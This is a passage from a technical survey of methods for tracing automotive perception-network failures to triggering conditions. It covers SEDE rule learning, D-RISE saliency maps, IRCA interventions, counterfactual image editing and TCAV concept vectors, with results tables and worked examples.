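3. Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°, the network fails.
4. Otherwise, if it is tilted 60° or less, the network is correct.
5. In all remaining cases, the network fails.

These simplify to a single condition. The network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34°, or if it is turned at least 13.34° and also tilted more than 60°.

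### Why the passing images matter

Suppose all the failing images in a cluster show a head turned beyond 50 degrees, a lamp on the left and brown eyes. These images alone don't show which of the three features caused the failures. If the most similar passing images also show brown eyes and a lamp on the left, but a head turned to 45 degrees, the two sets differ only in head angle.

The similarity also makes the threshold more precise. A failure at 52 degrees and a success at 49 place the threshold between those two values, whereas a success at 0 degrees would place it only between 0 and 52.

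Comparing a failing image with its passing neighbour is close to an intervention, but SEDE may change several settings at once between them. If the passing images differ in both head angle and lamp position, PART could pick either one. An engineer could test whether the head angle matters by rendering the failing image again with only that setting changed, but SEDE does not include this step.

SEDE also partly undoes the benefit of the passing images. PART leaves out any setting whose range is the same in both sets, and Fahmy and colleagues were concerned that this could drop something important. In their example, everyone in the cluster and in the nearby passing images is looking up, so the learned rule doesn't mention it. SEDE therefore adds the lowest and highest values among the failing images for every setting that PART left out. This restores "looking up by more than 10 degrees", but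 it would also restore the brown eyes if all the failing images happened to have them. Only the variety of PaiR's images protects against that. Engineers should keep the two parts of the condition separate, because only the part that PART learned is evidence about the cause.

### Tests on three cabin networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one network that locates 27 points on the face. One head-pose network and the landmark network used a simulator with 13 settings, and the other head-pose network used a more detailed simulator with 23. HUDD had grouped the photographs on which the networks failed into 31 clusters. PaiR generated simulated images belonging to 27 of these clusters, compared with 26 and 23 for two existing genetic algorithms, and SEDE derived a rule for 26.

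The researchers checked each rule by generating 500 simulated images with settings drawn at random from within the rule's ranges. The table compares the networks' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on simulated images from the whole range of settings.

| Network | Settings | Clusters with a rule | Accuracy, all settings | Worst rule | Average over rules | Mildest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
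| Head pose, simple simulator | 13 | 7 of 10 | 87.0% | 6.2% | 50.0% | 79.8% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 23 | 10 of 11 | 85.2% | 34.0% | 49.2% | 66.6% |
| Landmarks | 13 | 9 of 10 | 43.2% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 39.2% |

In the most dangerous region, accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules, but some regions were much less dangerous than others. In one, the head-pose network was still right about four times in five.

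These results show that the networks do badly on simulated faces that satisfy the rules. The researchers did not test whether the networks also fail more often on photographs that satisfy a rule. They could have tested this for head pose, because BIWI, the public collection they used, records the head angle for every photograph.

Retraining provides indirect evidence about photographs. The researchers generated 50 new images per rule, added them to the training data and measured accuracy on the real test photographs. They compared this accuracy with the results of adding the same number of simulated images that were either random or selected by HUDD.

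| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE's images raised accuracy on all three networks, by up to 18 percentage points, while the alternatives made two of the networks worse. This suggests that SEDE's images share something important with the real failures. But the gains would probably be smaller for new drivers, because SEDE had derived its rules from failures in the same photographs that measured the improvement. The researchers also kept, from every three retrained networks, the one that scored best on those photographs. For head pose, all 500 test photographs showed the same person.

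The searches are also slow. Together they took about 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 hours with the detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

### From a rule to an estimate of exposure

A risk assessment needs to consider how often a dangerous condition occurs, which engineers call exposure. Fahmy and colleagues name this as a use for SEDE's rules but don't carry out an estimate. For the condition about head angle and light, the calculation would be:

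exposure = P(head beyond 60°) × P(light above 45°, given head beyond 60°)

Suppose recordings from cars show that drivers' heads are beyond 60 degrees for 2% of driving time, and that the light is above 45 degrees for 30% of that 2%. The exposure is then 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of driving time, or 1.8 hours a year for someone who drives 300 hours a year.

The 30% has to be measured over the moments when drivers' heads are turned. Drivers may turn their heads mostly at junctions in town in the middle of the day, when the sun is high. If the light is above 45 degrees in half of those moments, the exposure rises to 1%, or 3 hours a year. Multiplying the two overall frequencies would not account for this connection.

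The network may be wrong for only part of the time that the condition holds. The 1.8 hours of exposure contain about 1.6 hours of failure if the network fails on 90% of images in the region, and about 22 minutes if it fails on 20%, as in SEDE's mildest region. These failure rates also need correcting for real driving, because SEDE draws its settings at random from the whole region. Real drivers who turn their heads beyond 60 degrees may rarely go beyond 70, where the network might do better or worse than its average for the region.

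The same method would suit the example of the pedestrian detector and low sun. A rule that gave the sun's height and its angle to the camera could be combined with the car's usual routes and the sun's position at each hour. Engineers would then have a measurement of how low sun affects the detector and an estimate of how often it occurs.

### What the simulator leaves out

SEDE's rules are also limited to the factors that someone chose to include as simulator settings. SEDE can discover that one of these settings has an unexpected effect, or that several are dangerous together. In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the settings had less than half the variance found in random images, which the researchers took as a sign that the failures depended on combinations of settings. For one cluster, SEDE found no failing images, and the researchers suspect the cause was jewellery, which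 their simulator can't draw. All four clusters that PaiR failed to reach involved the simpler simulator.

An engineer can notice such a gap and go back to the photographs. It would be worse if the simulator reproduced the heatmap by varying the wrong factor. Suppose visible teeth cause head-pose errors, as one HUDD cluster suggested, and the simulator can't open the mouth. PaiR might still find head angles that give similar heatmaps, and PART would then produce a precise rule about head angle instead of teeth. Similarly, a simulator that can move the sun but can't dirty the windscreen might reduce "low sun through a smeared windscreen" to "low sun".

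SEDE also depends on HUDD having grouped the right photographs. Because the radius extends to the farthest member, a single misplaced photograph can enlarge the cluster and admit unrelated simulated images. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and cite HUDD's earlier evaluation as reassurance, but the later comparison of 99 pipelines found that clusters based on heatmaps often mixed several causes.

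Even with a good cluster, the network may respond to different evidence in a photograph and in its simulated counterpart. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on road scenes with three networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels that changed. They then compared the maps for photographs with those for matching images from ten image generators. Similar appearance and similar outputs were poor predictors of whether the maps matched.

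This supports SEDE's choice to match images by heatmap rather than appearance. It also means a simulated face can look realistic and produce the same error as a photograph, but for a different reason.

### Attempts on road scenes

Fahmy and colleagues did not test SEDE on road images because they had no industrial case. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues had already learned rules for road scenes, but from simulated failures, in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019). They tested a car detector on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, recorded the hour, the weather, and the position, model and colour of each car, and learned which values went with errors.

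In one scenario, three cars merged into the lane ahead while the rising sun caused glare. The detector failed on 38.3% of these images. The best rule for failures required a time before 8:00, the game's "neutral" weather, a certain heading for one car and a low red value in the paint of another. On 500 new images that satisfied the rule, the failure rate was 83.4%. The early hour fits the glare that the researchers built into the scenario. The paint colour is less expected. It might matter because a dark car is hard to see against the sun, or it might be a coincidence in the sample. Changing only the colour would show which.

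Rules may work less well when the simulator's settings leave out a cause of failure. In another scenario, where one car partly hid a second, restricting scenes to those that fit the best rule raised the failure rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%. The game had added pedestrians that the researchers could neither remove nor record, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that these pedestrians are why one of their rule-learning methods did poorly in this scenario.

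More recent work on road scenes has mostly moved away from rules. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) used a generative network to turn simulated streets into realistic European ones and searched them for scenes that a road-segmentation network handled badly. Retraining on these scenes raised accuracy by eight percentage points. But the search varied only the car's position and orientation, and engineers still had to inspect the images to work out what was wrong. For safety analysis, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) likewise recommends clustering the failing images.

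*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains failures in words. The system records which visual concepts a driving network relied on during a simulated failure, how uncertain the network was, and how its steering and braking changed. A vision-language model writes a diagnosis from this record, and a language model turns the diagnosis into new simulated scenarios for retraining. In one case, a wrong-way car approached and the network kept the throttle open, braking only in the last frame. The system classed this as hesitation.

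Retraining raised the average success rates of four driving networks from 22–37% to 86–93%. Two methods that generated scenarios without such a diagnosis reached 42–70%. The test pooled scenarios from all the methods, and Do and colleagues do not say that they kept the test scenarios separate from those used for retraining, so the gains may be overstated.

In ISO 21448's terms, "hesitates when a car approaches head-on" describes a functional insufficiency more than a triggering condition. It has no threshold for distance, speed or light, so an engineer could not use it to calculate exposure, as they could with a SEDE rule. SPHINX starts from simulated drives, so it can't explain a failure whose cause its simulator leaves out.

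## Saliency maps of object-detector errors and tests of cause

HUDD and SEDE trace an error back from the network's output. A detector that misses a pedestrian gives them no output to start from.

Even when a detector misses an object, it has usually proposed a box that overlaps it. A detector first proposes many boxes, each with a position, a score for containing any object, and a probability for each class. It then discards boxes that score below a threshold and boxes that overlap a better-scoring one (non-maximum suppression). *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) breaks down the misses of a detector that finds drones with an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. Of 15,215 missed drones, 67.6% had a well-placed box that scored too low, 21.7% had only a badly placed box, and 8.7% had a box that suppression removed. The remaining 2.0% had no overlapping box, and in all 302 of those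 cases the sensor had registered nothing where the drone was. The proportions would differ for pedestrians and ordinary cameras, but detectors probably also propose low-scoring boxes for many of the pedestrians they miss.

### Covering parts of the picture

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced a method called D-RISE that can explain such misses. It covers random parts of the picture and records how close the detector comes to reporting a box that the analyst has chosen. It works as follows:

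1. The software generates 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell is open or closed with equal probability. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount.
2. It lays each mask over the picture and runs the detector.
3. It compares every box the detector proposes with the target box and keeps the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
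4. It adds up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the saliency map.

The similarity between the target t and a proposed box j has three factors:

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖) × Oⱼ

L is a box's position. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. P is the list of class probabilities, and the middle factor, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions. Oⱼ is the score for containing an object, which is left out for detectors that don't compute one. The formula multiplies the factors, so one low factor makes the result low. For example, factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.36.

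With Mᵢ for mask i and wᵢ for its weight, the map is:

H = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ, where wᵢ = maxⱼ s(t, j)

The target can come from a human annotation instead of the detector. For a missed pedestrian, the analyst can use the annotator's box, with the probability of "pedestrian" set to 1. The map then marks the parts of the image that bring the detector closer to reporting the pedestrian.

Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map marked the backpack's straps. They suggest that in such cases the detector picked up useful features but lost the object in later processing, for example during suppression. A map that marks nothing relevant suggests that the detector never learned the necessary features. The first case may call for a change to the threshold or the suppression step, while more training images might help in the second.

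A saliency map of a missed detection can still fail to show the condition that caused it. Suppose the masks show or hide three regions: a man, a patch of glare beside him, and a stretch of road. The similarity is 0 when the man is hidden, 0.2 when he and the glare are both visible, and 0.6 when he is visible without the glare. Summing the eight possible masks, each weighted by its similarity, gives 1.6 for the man, 0.8 for the road and 0.4 for the glare. The heatmap would show the man in red and the rest in blue, with the glare a little darker than the road. An analyst who looked only for red would overlook the glare, the only region that lowered the similarity. Analysts can instead search directly for harmful regions. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) did this for missed radio signals and found that, in two of three groups, erasing the highest-ranked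 regions raised the detector's score more than erasing random ones.

Covering the glare also doesn't undo its effect on the rest of the picture, such as lower contrast across the man's coat. A street scene that is half blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, so the detector's response to it may be a poor indicator of how it behaves in ordinary driving.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a detector with a planted flaw. They trained the detector on pictures in which they had drawn a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant. When they later placed the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant that wasn't there, and the map highlighted the dot. The average map over the hydrants the detector found also had a conspicuous mark at the top left, so an engineer could have noticed the flaw from correct detections, before any failure. However, the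 researchers already knew about the dot, and they found no such anomaly when they clustered the maps of a detector without a planted flaw.

The method is slow. With 5,000 masks, one picture took 70 seconds on one common detector and 170 on another, using a graphics card of the time. At those speeds, 5,000 missed pedestrians would take about four days on the first detector and ten on the second. The method also needs the detector's weak boxes. If a carmaker has bought a detector that returns only its final detections, most masks may have a weight of zero for a missed object.

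### Counting what the maps mark

A triggering condition has to hold for many pictures, but a saliency map describes only one. In the master's thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, Kolb (2025) looked for features that recur across maps. Kolb wrote the thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with advisors from the university, a Fraunhofer institute and Porsche.

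Kolb generated saliency maps for a detector's errors and had Gemini, Google's language model, name the features the maps marked. Software then combined the names, sorted them into a hierarchy and counted them. Kolb did this for five types of error and compared the counts with those from error-free samples, which serve the same purpose as the passing images in SEDE.

Suppose the maps mark a pram for 30 of 200 missed pedestrians and for 10 of 200 detected ones. They mark prams three times as often among the misses, so prams are worth investigating.

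In the comparison, some features were significantly more or less common among the errors. For one error type, Kolb examined these features by hand and found a concrete cause. Saliency maps alone could not establish whether or how a feature caused the errors. Kolb concludes that they narrow the search to features that may be error-prone, which someone must then analyse in depth.

The feature that a saliency map marks may only accompany the cause of an error. For example, people with prams may walk behind parked cars more often, and the detector may miss them because the cars hide them. A map also marks a location without showing which property of the object there mattered. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light, which a map can mark without showing whether the network used its colour. Nor does a map show whether a marked pedestrian mattered because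 of the direction he was facing.

An analyst who compares the counts of 400 feature names at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 20 differences by chance, so the features that differ need checking on fresh data. The names can also be wrong. *VISLIX* (2025) marked some of a language model's explanations of single detector errors as incorrect.

In a second design, Kolb trained a separate model to predict the detector's errors and generated saliency maps for that model instead. This model always outputs "error" or "no error", so there is an output to explain even when the detector reports nothing. But there were too few examples of each error type, and the model memorised its training data without learning what the errors had in common. The first design also became more reliable with more errors, but it could work with fewer.

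*LFA* (2026), a system that predicts a detector's misses while the car drives, labels a picture as an error if the detector misses any object in it. Pooling errors this way gives the model many more examples to learn from than five separate error types would. But a pedestrian in glare and a half-hidden cyclist get the same label, so the saliency maps of such a model may mix several conditions and make causes harder to find.

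The first design has an advantage over a checklist for finding unlisted factors, because its features come from the maps and don't have to be chosen in advance. But like HUDD's heatmaps, it is probably less suited to causes that affect the whole image, and the language model must be able to name what the maps mark.

### Correcting one module at a time

To establish a cause, engineers have to change one thing and see whether the error disappears. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates this test for perception software that combines a camera with a lidar. The study mainly uses Autoware, an open-source driving system. One module finds objects in the lidar points with a neural network, another groups neighbouring points into obstacles, and a third detects objects in the camera image. Other modules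 merge these results and track the objects over time.

The IRCA method represents the modules as a graph, with an arrow from each module to those that use its output. It then records whether each module missed an obstacle, reported one that wasn't there, gave an object the wrong class, or got its position, size or motion wrong. Many modules look faulty after a failure because an early error passes to later modules. To find which modules caused the failure, IRCA replaces a module's output with the correct one, which the simulator supplies, and runs the scene again.

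The order of the tests saves time. Where two branches of the graph meet, IRCA first corrects the last module of the shorter branch. If this makes the merged result right, IRCA drops the other branch from the search. Otherwise, it drops the corrected branch. It then repeatedly halves the remaining chain until it isolates the responsible modules. For real faults, this took three interventions and just under five minutes on average.

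Wang and colleagues compared IRCA with three other methods. DVCA uses a binary search to find the cause of a driving violation. AID combines statistical debugging with interventions and assumes a single cause. RCD normally learns the links between causes from data, but the researchers gave it the same graph as IRCA. The real faults came from seven groups of problems developers had reported to the Autoware project, and the researchers injected the others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of blamed modules that were responsible with the share of responsible modules the method found.

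| Method | Real faults | One injected fault | Several injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 95.4% | 96.7% | 88.6% |
| AID | 75.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% |
| DVCA | 67.2% | 91.2% | 57.3% |
| RCD | 47.2% | 87.1% | 59.6% |

All four methods do well with a single fault. IRCA has an advantage when several modules fail together, because AID and DVCA tend to stop before finding all the failed modules.

For real faults, a diagnosis counted as right if it matched any one set of modules whose correction would have prevented the failure, and there were often several such sets. When Wang and colleagues averaged over all the sets, the score for the version with camera and lidar fell from 97% to 65%. Accepting any match is generous but seems fair for repairs, since one fix is enough. It also means that "cause" here refers to a place where a correct output would have prevented the failure, and there may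 be more than one.

The researchers also drove a test car through a small community. Its perception system missed a pedestrian who stood about 13 metres ahead, very close to a stationary car. IRCA attributed the failure to the module that groups laser points, and when the researchers corrected that module's output, the system perceived the pedestrian.

In ISO 21448 terms, IRCA identified the component with the output insufficiency. The triggering condition was probably the pedestrian's closeness to the car. In a similar case reported by developers, the same module had merged a cyclist and a nearby vehicle into one obstacle. Wang and colleagues varied weather, light, distance and object size to create failures, but their interventions changed only module outputs, and they did not test the triggering condition by moving the pedestrian. An engineer could apply the same logic to the scene by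 moving the pedestrian a metre away from the car in the simulator and rerunning it with everything else unchanged.

That step would need one change to the method, because IRCA assumes that each fault on a causal path is enough to produce the failure. Wang and colleagues found no faults in Autoware that did harm only in combination, but triggering conditions often combine. If a detector fails only when the sun is low and the windscreen is smeared, removing either condition prevents the failure, but neither causes it alone. Engineers would have to add each condition alone and then both together to detect this.

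### Editing the scene in a photograph

Moving a pedestrian is easy in a simulator, but in a photograph it requires repainting the scene, which generative networks can now do automatically. A counterfactual explanation is a version of a picture with small, meaningful changes that lead the perception network to a different decision. Tiny adversarial perturbations also change decisions, but a person can't see them and so learns nothing from them.

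Zemni and colleagues, at the car-parts supplier Valeo and Sorbonne University, built OCTET to produce such pictures for street scenes. It describes a scene as 40 "blobs". Each blob has a position, size, shape and angle, and a list of numbers for its appearance. In a well-trained generator, a blob corresponds roughly to one element of the scene, such as a car. OCTET first finds the blobs that reproduce the photograph, and then looks for new blobs z that minimise:

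L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ × L_dist(z, z_q)

G(z) is the image the generator produces from the blobs, and M is the network under study. The first term is small when the network makes the desired decision y. The second term adds up how far the blobs have moved or changed from the original ones, z_q, and favours changing a few blobs over changing all of them slightly. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

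In one scene, the network did not output "stop" although the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. OCTET's edits to the image showed that the network would have output "stop" if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. The analyst can also limit the edits to one object to test a suspicion about it.

Zemni and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people find a flaw. They trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right, but deliberately biased it so that vehicles on the left influenced its answer. Twenty people saw photographs, the network's decisions and OCTET's edited versions of the photographs, while another 20 saw only the photographs and decisions. When describing the network's behaviour, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, compared with nobody in the second.

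Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, tried to remove this dependence on a person's eye. Their system generates many counterfactual pictures, has a vision-language model describe what changed in each, and has a language model summarise the descriptions as possible rules. It then tests each rule by editing the suspected feature c into pictures that lack it and out of pictures that have it. The causal effect is the average change in the decision over N pictures:

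effect(c) = (1/N) Σₓ [ M(x with c) − M(x without c) ]

M is 1 if the network outputs "cannot turn right" and 0 otherwise. On the same flawed network, dense traffic had an effect of 51%, dense traffic in the left lane (the planted flaw) 45%, and dense traffic close to the car 27%. Methods that used GPT-4 to guess possible flaws without any counterfactual pictures did not find the planted flaw, though a current model might do better.

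GIFT can also test combinations of features. For a network that judged whether faces were old, adding or removing glasses had an effect of 11.5% and a receding hairline 2.0%, but the two together had an effect of 24.6%. Engineers who tested each feature only on its own would have underestimated the combined effect.

This is stronger evidence about unlisted factors than the saliency maps provide, because the researchers identified the suspected feature from the network's behaviour and confirmed it with an intervention. However, they had planted the flaw themselves. The networks in these driving tests judged manoeuvres or marked the drivable area, so an engineer would have to adapt the methods to a pedestrian detector. The search could then start from a pedestrian the detector finds and look for the smallest change that makes the detector miss them, without needing a camera recording of the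 failure.

### When the edited picture is unrealistic

Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, rates saliency maps as unfaithful to the network and counterfactual explanations as faithful. He helped to develop OCTET and GIFT, which both use counterfactual explanations. The second rating also depends on the edit changing only what the analyst thinks it changes. If a system paints an umbrella over a pedestrian and leaves a smear around the pedestrian's head, the detector may be reacting to the smear.

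Such side effects are common. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) lists shifted colours, distorted shapes and unrelated features introduced by editing. Street scenes are especially difficult. The method in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) altered most of each driving picture, so a changed decision could not be traced to any one feature. *SAFE* (2023), unrelated to the clustering tool of that name, uses a saliency map to steer the edit towards the regions that influence the network most. This may limit the side effects, but it also carries over any mistakes in the map.

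*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), a project with the carmaker Stellantis, uses a newer generator and reports more realistic pictures on standard benchmarks with much less computation. Researchers usually measure realism with FID, which compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any particular picture is sound. A picture can also look convincing and be physically wrong, for example if the sun is low but the shadows are short.

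An engineer can check for some of these problems. OCTET's unedited reconstruction of a photograph should lead to the same decision as the photograph, and the method's optimisation includes a term to encourage this. If the decisions differ, the generator is responsible. For an edit that adds an umbrella, the engineer can repaint the same area without one as a control. If the detector misses the pedestrian both times, the repainting is the more likely cause. For an important finding, the team could stage the scene on a test track, with and without the umbrella.

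The generator also limits what the search can find. OCTET uses a generator trained on BDD100k, a public collection of 100,000 driving scenes. If a collection contains no electric scooters, a generator trained on it probably can't generate one, so the search would not show that the detector misses scooter riders.

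## Concept analysis of what a detector has learned

An engineer can easily collect fifty photographs of electric scooters, even when a generator can't produce images of them. Concept analysis can use such a collection to test whether a detector has learned a property and whether that property affects its output. The property can be one that the detector doesn't report. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that outputs only "pedestrian" but may have learned something like "head" or "leg".

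### From example pictures to a score

Most later work builds on a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Applied to a pedestrian detector and the concept "legs", it works as follows:

1. The analyst collects pictures that show legs, and a second set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search for some concepts.
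2. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the two sets of activations.
4. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, on the side of the leg pictures, is the concept activation vector, or concept vector for short.
5. For each picture of a pedestrian, the software calculates how the pedestrian score would change if the activations moved slightly along the concept vector.

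The quantity in the last step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(a + εv) − h(a) ] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations on picture x, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The function h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a pedestrian score. Its gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the score changes with each neuron's activation. Suppose the layer has three neurons, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then S = 0.30 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.14, so moving the activations slightly towards "legs" raises the pedestrian score for this picture.

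The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of pedestrian pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of pedestrian pictures)

If S is positive for 82 of 100 pedestrian pictures, the score is 0.82. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it doesn't measure how much legs matter.

A score of 0.82 also cannot be interpreted without a comparison, because even a random set of pictures yields a vector. A random vector can score high by chance if the gradients are similar for all pedestrians. In the extreme case where the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so every vector scores 0 or 1 unless it has no effect. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5.

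The scores of random vectors are also useful for comparison. Suppose the "legs" vectors score between 0.78 and 0.86 across the runs, and vectors that separate one random set from another score between 0.40 and 0.61. Then 0.82 is good evidence that legs matter. If the random vectors scored anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.82 would be weak evidence. The t-test alone can be too weak a check, since with 500 runs even an average of 0.52 may differ significantly from 0.5.

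Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) apply this to detectors in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* by calculating the derivative for a single box's class score. When the detector has missed a pedestrian, they use the unfiltered box that best overlaps the pedestrian's position. The analyst can then ask which concepts would have raised the missed pedestrian's score.

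### From an insufficiency to a triggering condition

In concept analysis, the linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates how well the layer encodes the concept. *FastCAV* (2025) treats low accuracy as a sign that the network has not learned the concept well enough. The TCAV score indicates whether the network's output depends on the concept.

Under ISO 21448, each result is evidence of a functional insufficiency, not a triggering condition. The engineer still has to work out what kind of scene would activate that insufficiency. The table gives three hypothetical cases.

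| Finding | Possible insufficiency | Potential triggering condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legs" scores high, other body parts don't | The detector depends on seeing legs | A parked car hides the legs | Hide the legs, then an equal area of the torso |
| The network barely encodes "legs" | The detector can't recognise a person by the legs | An open van door hides everything except the legs | Show only the legs, then only the head and torso |
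| "Pavement" raises the pedestrian score | The detector treats the surroundings as evidence | A person stands on grass | Change the ground and leave the person as they are |

The evidence can come from correct detections, as with the blue dots on the fire hydrants, so an engineer could predict, before the detector has missed anyone, that it would miss a person on grass.

Unlike heatmaps, concept vectors also work for conditions that affect the whole picture, such as fog. The analyst can collect foggy and clear pictures and fit a vector to them. If moving along this "fog" vector lowers the pedestrian score for most pictures, fog is worth testing, although any engineer would already plan to test it.

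The prediction may still be wrong. A low accuracy can mean that the network encodes legs in a different layer, or in a way that a flat boundary can't capture. The derivative describes a very small step in the activations, which may not correspond to any possible picture, whereas a parked car hides the legs completely, and the detector might still find the person from the head and torso. The last column of the table therefore matters most. If the miss rate doesn't change when the person moves from pavement to grass, the engineer can drop the condition, whatever its TCAV score.

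### Whether the vectors are repeatable

Analysts cannot base a safety argument on a concept vector that changes every time they fit it. In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues at the supplier Continental and Anhalt University of Applied Sciences tested how stable concept vectors are across repeated fits in the object detectors YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD. For each of the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso", they cut 100 image patches out of photographs of people and pasted them onto random noise. They used 80 of these samples per concept for training and the other 20 for testing.

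They fitted each vector 15 times from different starting conditions and calculated:

stability = separation × consistency

Separation is the F1 score for telling the concept from the other two. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. In YOLOv5's best layer, a separation of about 0.96 and a consistency of 0.955 gave a stability of 0.915.

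The result depended heavily on the form of the vector. Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to one pattern at every position in the picture. The original TCAV method gives every channel a separate weight at every position, so a very long vector has to be fitted to 80 samples. The researchers compared this with shorter vectors that average over positions or channels. The table shows the stability of each form in its best layer.

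| Detector | Weight per channel | Weight per position | Weight per channel and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |

Vectors with one weight per channel were the most stable in all three detectors. They do not depend on where the legs are in the picture, which suits road scenes. The researchers advise using at least 40 to 60 samples per concept, because 80 usually gave only slightly better results.

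They also checked whether noise affected the sign of the derivative, on which the TCAV score depends. They averaged the gradients over 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture and compared the result with the ordinary gradient. The signs agreed in at least 90% of cases in every layer they tested. In the last layer tested in one image classifier, 500 zebra pictures and three concepts gave 1,500 derivatives, of which exactly 500 were positive. This suggests that one concept scored 1 and the other two scored 0, the all-or-nothing pattern that makes a comparison with random vectors necessary.

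These tests were easy in some respects, because telling legs from heads on a background of noise is simpler than finding them in a street. The tests also included only people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, for example 100 by 200, so the study contains no evidence about distant pedestrians.

### What else a vector may have captured

A vector can be repeatable and still represent the wrong concept. If nearly every picture of legs also shows pavement, the classifier can separate the two sets by the pavement. The analyst would then label the vector "legs", find a high score, and test the detector on people whose legs are hidden, when they should have tested it on people on grass.

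In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a classifier can be when it relies on such accompanying features. They tested 148 kinds of object with ResNet50, a common image classifier. For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary concept classifier, collected pictures without horses that it labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier with these pictures in place of the real horses. Averaged over all the objects, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time and the second ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

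The second classifiers were trained without any examples of the object in question, so high accuracy doesn't show that a vector represents its label. Some of what they learned may have been reasonable, since a cow looks somewhat like a horse. But the vector for "car" clearly responded to road and vegetation, and vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

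Analysts can reduce the problem through their choice of pictures. For "legs", they could include people on grass, sand and snow among the positive examples, and empty pavements among the negative ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the choice of negative examples can change a vector's meaning substantially. They also recommend fitting vectors in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts and checking whether a vector depends on position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got vectors that fitted the objects better by using object outlines during training.

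Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues studied the effect of backgrounds in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025). They used a method related to TCAV that classifies every position in the activations to mark where a concept appears in the image. They tested seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5 and DETR, on more than 50 concepts. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto ten kinds of background, and used IoU, as D-RISE does, to measure how well the marked area overlapped the object's true outline.

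The next table shows how much the IoU on roads differed from the IoU on arbitrary backgrounds, as a percentage of the latter. The first column of figures is for vectors trained on all the pictures of a concept together, and the second is for vectors trained on one picture at a time and then averaged.

| Concept | Trained together | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | −9.7% | −5.3% |
| Car | −6.8% | −2.5% |
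| Person | −2.3% | +1.9% |
| Red fox | −0.9% | −2.4% |
| Wild boar | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Cow | +0.2% | +0.5% |

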